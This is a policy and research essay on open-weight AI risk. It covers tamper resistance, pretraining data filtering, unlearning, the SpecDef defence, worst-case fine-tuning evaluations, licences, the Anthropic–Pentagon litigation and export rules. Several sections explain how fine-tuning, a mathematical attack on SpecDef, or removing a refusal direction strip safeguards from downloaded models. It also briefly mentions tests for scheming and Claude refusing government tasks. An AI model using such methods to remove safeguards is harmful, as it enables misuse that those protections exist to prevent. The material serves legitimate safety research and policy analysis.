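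A safety check inside the client software would have been much weaker, because users can read leaked code and remove the check from their own copy. A provider should therefore run any check that matters on its own servers and assume that users can alter the client.

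## Can limits survive in weights that anyone can download?

People who download an open-weight model run all of it on their own computers, so they can switch off any filter that comes with it. The only limits left are those the developer built into the weights, such as a trained refusal or a gap in the model's knowledge. Users can try to remove these too, by training the model further, and tamper resistance is the amount of effort this takes.

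### What a claim of tamper resistance means

Let θ stand for the weights, U(θ) for the model's score on useful tasks and H(θ) for its score on harmful ones. The developer has to choose θ so that

U(θ) is as high as possible, and H(A(θ)) < τ for every alteration A in the set 𝒜ₖ

The threshold τ is the maximum harmful ability the developer will tolerate. The set 𝒜ₖ contains the alterations the developer claims to have defended against, each using at most *k* training steps. In one step, the training software processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.

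The limit *k* is essential because, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defence can only make this more laborious. Even a large *k* may be cheap to reach. In one experiment, an attack of about 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two high-end chips. At a hypothetical rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that attack would cost about $100.

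The choice of alterations matters just as much. People can fine-tune a model, delete some of its weights, merge it with another model or change its activations while it runs. They can also leave the weights alone and connect the model to a search engine, which supplies facts it never learned. Even an attacker who only fine-tunes can choose the data and the learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, so a defence that survives 500 small steps may fail after 60 large ones.

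In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for the change to the weights that forces an attacker to take the most steps, rather than fixing *k* in advance. They exclude attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or distil one, since no change to the published weights would stop them. They also count a defence as successful if fine-tuning ruins the model, because an attacker has no use for a model that writes gibberish.

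### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that refuses to explain a subject still contains the information, and a little fine-tuning can make the model provide it. If the developer removes material on that subject from the training data, an attacker has to train the model on it first.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology. A filter first searched every document for terms on a list of suspicious words. About 92% passed and went straight into the training data. The strictest version discarded the other 8%, which included a lot of harmless science. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put back the ones it approved. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

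The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered data. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used questions about related but harmless biology. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guesswork, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. The filtered models knew much less of this biology than the unfiltered one and did as well on unrelated subjects.

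The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the missing topics. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The paper's claim of a more than tenfold improvement is based on this comparison.

The effects of filtering also lasted through harmless fine-tuning. When the team trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, a leading post-training safeguard quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. This is useful to companies that want to adapt a model for their own work without accidentally making it dangerous.

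But the filtered models could still answer dangerous questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding the post-training safeguard blocked this, but combining supplied passages with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find the passage could read it without the model. That is a fair point about a single fact, but a model might also help a novice find and combine many passages. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field searches its literature less effectively than one that has it.

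Later results are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on the full datasets, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. The remaining data was probably still large enough to cover most of the subject.

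*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. The effect was stronger in larger models. However, fine-tuning on the missing virus families restored the lost performance, and this cost about $80 in computing even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

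This weakens a common argument for releasing such models. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. An attacker still needs the right data, but it may be easy to get because many researchers depend on public collections of viral sequences. Filtering can offer more protection where the missing knowledge is scarce or hard to organise.

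Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the evidence so far that filtering out a whole scientific field can work, while filtering out toxic language or a very narrow topic does not. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Training a finished model to forget or resist

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have also tried to protect finished models through unlearning, which is further training that suppresses particular knowledge. One leading method, circuit breaking, preserves the model's activations on harmless text but turns those on dangerous text at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can't use them. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering when nobody had altered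 the weights.

Another approach simulates the attack during training. The software makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy for harm, and then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. It repeats this many times, trying to minimise

L_useful(θ) − λ · L_harmful(A(θ))

Each L is a loss, which is high when the model does a task badly, and A(θ) is the attacked copy. The developer chooses λ, the weight given to resisting the attack relative to keeping the model useful.

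The best-known version is TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute, is hard to run reliably, and had made models less fluent in earlier tests. Such methods also prepare a model for only a narrow class of attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea with larger simulated attacks.

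Rosati and colleagues retested ten earlier defences at several learning rates. They counted the training steps each model took to score 60% on a set of biology questions. Most runs stopped after about 510 steps if the model had not reached that score. The table shows some of the results.

| Defence | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 10 |
| Circuit breaking | 300 | 23 |
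| Another unlearning method, RMU | Not reached | 23 |
| Simulated tampering (TAR) | Not reached | 66 |
| Filtered training data | Not reported | 126 |

At the highest rate, TAR delayed the attacker by only 56 steps compared with no defence, a weakness that testing only at the lowest rate would have missed.

Filtering lasted longest at the highest rate, but only about twice as long as TAR, so the tenfold gain did not carry over to this test. The comparison is rough because O'Brien and colleagues built the filtered model themselves, while the others were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Reaching the pass mark also depends on more than dangerous knowledge. The unprotected model started at 48% and took ten steps to reach 60%, which suggests some of the training taught the models how to take the test.

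Casper and colleagues put the best tamper resistance that independent testers have confirmed at several hundred training steps, whereas the inventors of defences often report surviving thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Part of the difference may be the units, since 10,000 examples in batches of 16 make only 625 steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) states a harsher conclusion in its title.

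### Making fine-tuning slower

A developer could leave the harmful knowledge in the model and try to make all further training painfully slow. The idea relies on the learning rate, η. Suppose that the loss depends on one weight, *w*, as ½*Lw*², where *L* measures how sharply the loss curves. A training step changes the weight to

*w* − η*Lw* = (1 − η*L*)*w*

If η is greater than 2/*L*, each step overshoots and leaves *w* further from its target. An attacker therefore has to take small steps when the loss is sharply curved.

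Suppose the attacker wants to change a second weight, along which the curvature is only 1. If the curvature along the first weight is 10,000, the learning rate η has to stay below 0.0002. The error in the second weight then shrinks by at most 0.02% a step, so halving it takes about 3,500 steps. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a learning rate of 0.5 would halve the error in a single step.

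Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, creates this problem on purpose. It stretches a few of the model's tables of weights by a large factor in certain directions. It then adds a second table that shrinks the result by the same factor, so the model's answers barely change but its loss curves far more sharply. In the paper's tests on language models, a large enough factor made fine-tuning collapse at every learning rate tried. Applying the method to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, takes less than 15 seconds.

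The paper also proves that an informed attacker can get round the defence. If the largest stretch in the model is *M*, an attacker who makes the model up to *k* times larger, where *k* is now a size and no longer a number of steps, can reduce it to

*M*^(1/*k*)

With *M* at one million, an attacker can bring the stretch down to 10 by using a model six times larger. If the developer squares *M* to a trillion, the attacker needs a model twelve times larger to get the same result. Squaring *M* therefore only doubles the size of the model the attacker needs, and *M* can grow only so large before the computer's arithmetic fails.

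Under the paper's assumptions, which cover most common designs, this limit applies to every method that slows training by sharpening the curvature. It leaves open what filtering can do, because filtering changes what the model has learned. The paper also acknowledges a simpler weakness in SpecDef, which is that someone who recognises the paired tables can combine them again.

SpecDef may still help prevent accidents, since a company that fine-tunes a model carelessly won't be trying to defeat SpecDef. But in its present form it slows all fine-tuning, including a hospital teaching the model the terms its staff use. Many people want open weights so that they can make such changes.

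### Locked and scrambled weights

Shevlane's 2022 table of controls included weights that need a key and weights that the developer has obfuscated, or scrambled. A developer could scramble a model so that it gives sensible answers only with a secret key, and give the key to approved users. This can work for a few trusted customers, but it keeps nobody out if anyone may download the model and get a key. Even if only approved users have keys, one of them can defeat the control by sharing an unlocked copy.

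Tying the model to particular hardware is stricter, because the weights run only on a chip that can prove its identity. Casper and colleagues doubt this will suit more than niche uses, since it requires specialised chips that many smaller developers can't afford.

Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. A developer could publish an encrypted model and be the only one able to encrypt the questions people send it. But current systems can handle only tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has more than 100 billion.

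A developer can also give users part of the model and keep the rest on a server. The two parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing layers from what the server sends back. With any of these locks in place, users can't run the whole model independently, so it isn't really an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues treat these locks as possible steps toward a full release.

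### Testing the worst case before release

Because no defence is reliable, a developer needs to know what its model could do without one. Testing the released version can be badly misleading. On one biology test, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above human experts.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, data about the dangerous subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and for hacking, using practice puzzles from security contests.

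The biology version beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and did worse on the company's three other biology tests. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. The hacking version scored below o3.

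Before the release, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of danger, and whether the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to both. The comparison with rival models was cautious because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own, and similar training would probably have raised the rivals' scores and narrowed the gap.

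METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, while METR counted eight. One recommendation led OpenAI to add training data on faulty laboratory procedures, which made the simulated attacker stronger. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI would not reveal which scores would have counted as "High". OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance, but outsiders can't check how close the model came to them. The review did not cover what might happen if a better-funded biology company retrained the model and published the result.

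OpenAI took no special measures to make gpt-oss resist fine-tuning, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI's case for releasing the model therefore depended on what it could do once someone had removed its refusals.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, used similar tests for Inkling, a model it released on 15 July 2026 that takes text, images and sound. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests in 17 languages, a worst-case fine-tuning study and early access for four outside organisations. Among these, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, says the versions tested included some with suppressed refusals.

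Inkling's results in the internal tests were similar to those of other open-weight models, and Thinking Machines concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add material risk. The company also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. Thinking Machines gains from wide use of open models because it sells a fine-tuning service, but it also brought in four outside testers, which makes its conclusion easier to trust.

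Both companies relied heavily on comparing their models with ones that were already public. This is reasonable for one release, because an attacker gains little from a second model with the same abilities, but over many releases it can permit a large increase in danger. If each new model is allowed to score three points more than the last, ten releases can add 30 points without any of them looking like a significant advance. A fixed limit on harmful ability, like the "High" level in OpenAI's first question, prevents this if the developer keeps to it.

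The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November 2026, sets out such limits. It calls for worst-case fine-tuning tests before release and pairs "red lines", outcomes that a developer must not allow, with "yellow lines" that give early warning. It would set the yellow lines at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since the developer can't add a filter after release. A developer also has to consider who might misuse the model, where people will run it and how well society could cope.

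OpenAI's approach is more specific about how to simulate an attacker, while the framework is clearer about why an open model needs a wider margin. Neither removes the uncertainty about later attacks. A worst-case estimate can become too low after release because people will find better training data and tools to use with the same weights.

### Altered models in circulation

Most users don't need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because other people have already done it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of downloadable text models are versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. For comparison, *Beyond the Binary* counted more than 200,000 text models in total on Hugging Face in July 2025.

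These numbers don't measure how much harm the altered models do. Many may have hardly any users, and some people choose them because they are tired of refusals to harmless questions. But a few popular models can matter more than thousands of obscure ones. The clearest evidence of harm concerns image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

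People will probably keep producing altered models because the original safeguards are weak. In 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the safeguards of every one. Developers seldom measure how easily their safeguards can be defeated. Casper and colleagues looked for frontier open-weight models whose developers had reported worst-case fine-tuning tests before release, and found only gpt-oss.

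Hosting sites struggle to find altered models among the many files they store. Researchers can sometimes trace an altered model back to the release it was built from by comparing its weights with those of known models. A developer can also hide an identifying pattern in the weights. These methods help investigators identify a copy, but they don't stop anyone from running it.

### How far behind open models are

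Limits on a hosted model lose some of their value once people can download a model with the same abilities. The usual way to measure this is to take a new open model and find the first closed model that scored at least as well. If the open model came out on date *D* and the closed one on date *T*, then

lag = *D* − *T*

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, shows what this leaves out. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a broad index, as GPT-5.4 had 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and the 3.4 months say nothing about how long an open model would take to reach that.

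Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier also depend on which ability is measured. The research group Epoch AI has measured the lag on its broad index and on narrower tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

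| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Broad index, since January 2026 | 4 |
| AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 |

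The difference between public and private test results suggests that public tests overstate what open models can do, perhaps because developers tune their models to those tests. Epoch AI previously estimated an average lag of three months on its index, but a one-month increase is too small to show that the gap is widening. The best estimate of the lag in hacking, the ability that most worries governments, seems to be about half a year.

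### What the lag means for limits on hosted models

Open models can already do a lot of the work that hosted models' filters examine. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's work with Fable 5, an older Kimi model found the same flaws.

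For these abilities, a hosted model's filter mainly stops people who don't know about open models or can't run them. The largest open models still need expensive computers and some expertise, which the *Framework* counts as a real barrier. But only one person has to remove the safeguards, and a hosting company can run the altered copy for everyone else. The provider's filter still inconveniences honest users, so it becomes harder to justify as open models improve.

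Providers of closed models can still limit who uses abilities that open models lack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking, at the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was available by August 2026, so it roughly matches the best closed models of early 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so Mythos-class hacking was probably still beyond open models in the summer.

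If the lag stayed the same, open models would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026 and Mythos 5 around the end of the year. This is only an extrapolation, and a large jump in ability could take longer to copy. Still, it suggests developers should expect such limits to delay access to these abilities by months rather than years.

The value of those months depends on how people use them. Suppose defenders who already have a strong model fix half of the remaining flaws in important software every two months. After six months, only an eighth of the flaws would remain. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. A six-month delay helps less against biological weapons, because society can't prepare vaccines and screening for every possible threat in that time.

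### What open weights make possible

Open weights allow people to remove a model's refusals, but they also allow researchers to study how refusals work. Thinking Machines points out that the evidence that refusals are shallow came from open models, including the finding that removing a single direction from a model's activations can stop it from refusing. Developers of hosted models can use these findings to improve their safeguards. Some also build safeguards from open models, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss into classifiers that check text against a written policy.

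Privacy is another benefit. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to a provider or trust that provider to delete them. A security team can analyse an unfixed flaw without leaving the details in somebody else's logs. Open models also work where the internet connection is poor.

Users can adapt open models in ways that a provider may not offer or consider worth the expense, for example to a language with few speakers. They can keep the adapted version for as long as they like, whereas customers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI will normally lose their versions when OpenAI retires the original. A government order took Fable 5 away overnight, but it could not have done that to a model a company had already downloaded.

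This independence matters to countries as well as companies. If a few developers in one or two countries host all the strongest models, they can decide who may use those models and what values the models reflect. Open weights let other countries inspect those choices and change them, though a country still needs chips and skilled staff to do this.

These benefits are hard to quantify. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models, so it argued from the benefits of open-source software and open science in general. The harms are also uncertain. A developer who wrongly withholds weights can still release them later, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

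Thinking Machines therefore favours releasing models in stages, starting with API access for defenders and the public, then adding hosted fine-tuning, and releasing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Hosted fine-tuning can provide much of the adaptation people want, and approved researchers can get deeper access. But a hosted service can't give the hospital the same privacy or protect a customer from the provider's decisions. For those users, the practical alternative may be an open model several months behind the best. Such a model is good enough for many kinds of work, and releasing it adds little danger if models with the same abilities are already public.

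## Who should set the limits, and where does the law draw the line?

A hospital that relies on a hosted model can use it only in ways the provider allows. The provider may be tempted to set those limits for commercial reasons, permitting profitable uses and forbidding those that help its competitors. For example, Anthropic briefly made Fable 5 less helpful to people building rival models in June 2026, and did not tell them.

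Shevlane divides this objection into two parts at the end of *Structured access*. Developers may make bad decisions about who gets which abilities, especially when their income depends on those decisions. They also may not be accountable to anyone for them.

### Does open release spread power?

Shevlane doubts that publishing a model would solve the problem, drawing on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedoms and powers. A freedom lets people do something themselves, while a power lets them change what others may do. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like but no power over how others use it. For example, being able to download an image generator doesn't help a person whose face appears in fake pornography that a stranger made with it.

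People who talk about "democratising" AI can mean that many people should have the technology, or that the people it affects should decide together how others use it. Open release gives many people the technology but can prevent this collective control, because a community that votes to forbid some use has no way to enforce its decision on downloaded copies.

This is correct, but it leaves out Hohfeld's category of immunity, which protects people from someone else's power to change their legal position. Users have this protection when they hold weights under an irrevocable licence. A hosted service can't offer it without giving up the power to revoke access, so the choice is between protecting users from the provider and protecting everyone else from the users.

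Shevlane also argues that wide availability may mostly help people who are already powerful. Selling handcuffs to everyone would not spread the power to make arrests, because only the police have legal permission to use them on people. Similarly, an employer can install AI surveillance software on the staff's computers, but an employee can't install it on the boss's.

Some figures that Gomes collects in defence of open weights support this argument. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. When a developer publishes a very large model, those who already have the chips are best placed to use it.

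However, the handcuffs analogy shows that open release doesn't make power equal, but it doesn't show that hosting would make it more equal. Providers sell to employers too, so hosting helps the weaker side only if the provider turns powerful customers away.

Gomes's case rests mainly on the countries that can't train a leading model but can run a smaller one on ordinary servers. One objection is that hosted models are getting so cheap that being able to run your own hardly matters. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes answers that low prices replace dependence on chips with dependence on platforms. A ministry that pays almost nothing for a foreign service still has to send its data abroad and accept the provider's terms. The June suspension of Fable 5 is a good example of the risk.

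The evidence that restrictions drive people to unmonitored tools is more mixed. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months, which shows that determined buyers get round export controls. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that staff in their organisations used forbidden public AI tools. But those staff were disobeying an employer, and many may have just opened a popular hosted chatbot, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would do if governments restricted open weights.

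### Public rules in place of private ones

Shevlane's strongest reply accepts that developers should not have the final say. Shops don't choose the legal drinking age, and governments could likewise decide which AI abilities a provider may sell and to whom. Independent bodies could set the standards instead. Shevlane also suggests a central host for many developers' models, whose expert staff would make consistent decisions about access. University laboratories could use it too, since many can't afford to run their own secure service.

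This would answer the complaint about accountability better than open release does, because people outside the company could change the rules. It shares a weakness with the three-tier proposal for regulators, because somebody still has to choose between applicants. It also assumes that the government will be reasonably neutral. A government that buys AI for its army and police has a conflict of interest, and in 2026 that conflict reached the courts.

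### Terms of service and model licences

*Structured access* leaves legal terms aside, but nearly every developer uses them. A customer who opens an account accepts a contract with the provider. Someone who downloads a model gets a licence, which is permission to use the files on certain conditions.

Licences vary a lot in what they forbid. The Apache 2.0 licence that came with WizardLM-2 has no rules about purpose, so a scammer who uses the model breaks the law against fraud but not the licence. Meta's stricter licence for Llama 4 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and its use policy forbids military applications, among other things. Users who break the terms can lose their right to use the model and must then delete it.

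| | Hosted service | Open-weight model with a restrictive licence |
|---|---|---|
| **What the terms usually forbid** | Illegal and dangerous uses, sharing or reselling access without permission, training rival models | Illegal and dangerous uses; sometimes military use, or use by very large companies |
| **Who accepts them** | Every account holder | People who download from the official source; those who get a copy elsewhere may never see the terms |
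| **How the developer notices a breach** | Logs, filters, tips from other companies | News reports, research papers, complaints, or the user's own publicity |
| **What the developer can do** | Block requests, close the account, sue | Demand that the user stop, ask hosting sites to remove copies, sue |

A provider rarely needs a court to enforce its terms because it can cut off a customer's access. This makes enforcement quick and cheap, but it also means the company both interprets its own rules and punishes people for breaking them. If it closes an account by mistake, the customer has to persuade the same company to reopen it.

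Meta cannot cut off access in this way. To act against someone who uses Llama for a forbidden purpose, it has to learn of the use, identify who is responsible, and hope that a court in that person's country will help. Its legal claim may also be weak. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so a developer may need copyright to pursue someone who got the files from a friend. It is uncertain how far copyright protects a list of numbers computed by training software.

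Licences work better against a few visible companies than against many anonymous people. Very few firms have 700 million users, Meta knows who they are, and all of them have lawyers and money to lose. A rule against fraud is harder to enforce because it applies to many anonymous people with less to lose.

### The Pentagon contests Anthropic's terms

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 it could use Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the clearest account of the limits on these models.

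Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but unlike the filters on ordinary Claude, it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy for the department allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two bans and could not directly see what the department was doing. The policy therefore worked much like the licence of a downloaded model, except that the department still needed Anthropic to supply new versions.

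In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so "lawful" would be too weak a limit. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

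Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable when the two sides met on 24 February 2026, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both essential and a danger to national security.

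Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it, even on non-military work. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

### Two courts, two answers

The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

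Lin was also unconvinced that the department really feared sabotage. The department first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. The day after the department completed the designation, a senior official emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic had no hidden switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version,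 and the department can't keep using old versions forever. The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is about deliberate and deceptive interference and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. On the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

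The department has a serious argument on its side. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. A commander does need to know in advance what a tool will refuse to do.

That is a good reason to buy a different tool, which nobody disputed the department could do, but it is a weaker reason for the label. The two contested bans could not make Claude stop working, because they existed only as written terms. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could apply to almost any supplier of AI. Henderson's narrower reading fits better with a law whose other verbs include "sabotage".

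The two rulings do not formally conflict, because they concern different laws. The California judgment removes one designation and blocks the wider orders to agencies and contractors, while the Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the department's own supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

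The dispute complicates the worry about developers' power, because it shows that refusing a government is much harder than refusing an ordinary customer. Shevlane suggested that structured access could keep AI away from governments that want it for political repression. Anthropic refused a government, but the government could turn to a competitor the same day, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. The case also shows why the agency that buys the models should not set the public rules for them. The department wanted fewer limits on its own use, so a legislature would be more credible in setting those limits.

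### When does using a model count as exporting it?

Governments also have to decide whether using a hosted model means receiving the technology or only a service. The US order of June 2026 treated access as an export, although none of the people it covered would have received the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

China took nearly the opposite approach. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models that contain restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not access through APIs, websites and apps. A company in Singapore could therefore send requests to a restricted Chinese model without an export licence, but might need one to run the same model on its own servers.

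The draft sorts technologies into those that companies may not export and those they may export with permission. The banned group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and anything already public through an open release or a research paper would be exempt.

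Because of this exemption, the state has to act before a developer publishes a model. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. DeepSeek's own December rules also distinguish hosting a model from downloading it.

The commerce ministry gives misuse as one reason for the controls, and mentions systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The exemption for APIs fits that reason poorly, because a hacker abroad could ask a hosted model for the same software. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to keep the technology under Chinese control while letting Chinese companies sell access to it.

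The American order had the reverse problem. Restricting use made sense because officials worried about what people could do with Fable 5, but nationality is a poor predictor of misuse. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have let an American criminal keep using the model.

China may yet move closer to the American position. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

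### The EU's treatment of open and modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on whoever puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether customers download the model or reach it through an API. The amount of computation used in training largely determines how strict those duties are. As Gomes explains, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest obligations.

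A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare some of the technical documentation that others must supply. It still has to summarise its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, so developers of the most powerful open models have the same duties as developers of closed ones. A licence that limits a model to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify as free and open, so a developer that tries to control use through such a licence loses the exemption.

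People who modify a model can become responsible for it too, but only if the change is significant. Guidelines from the European Commission set the mark at one third of the computation that went into the original. A rough rule for training is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. That took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a modifier would have to use about 4 × 10²⁴ before taking on a provider's duties. Fine-tuning the whole model on 10 million tokens, which can be more than enough to remove its refusals, takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/600,000 of that threshold.

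Gomes calls this a blind spot, since the changes that matter most for safety are far too small to fall under the rule. But a lower threshold would impose a provider's paperwork on every hospital that trains a model on its own vocabulary, while someone who strips out refusals and uploads the result under a false name would ignore it. Other laws cover part of the gap. Under the EU's revised rules on product liability, a business that deploys a modified model can be liable for damage the model causes, and criminal law still applies to anyone who uses one to commit a crime.

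| | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | China's draft export controls | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What brings the rule into play** | Access by anyone abroad or any foreign national | Transfer of listed technology, or deployment of a model containing it, abroad | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU |
| **Use through an app or API** | Counts as an export | Not covered | Covered, with the duties on the provider |
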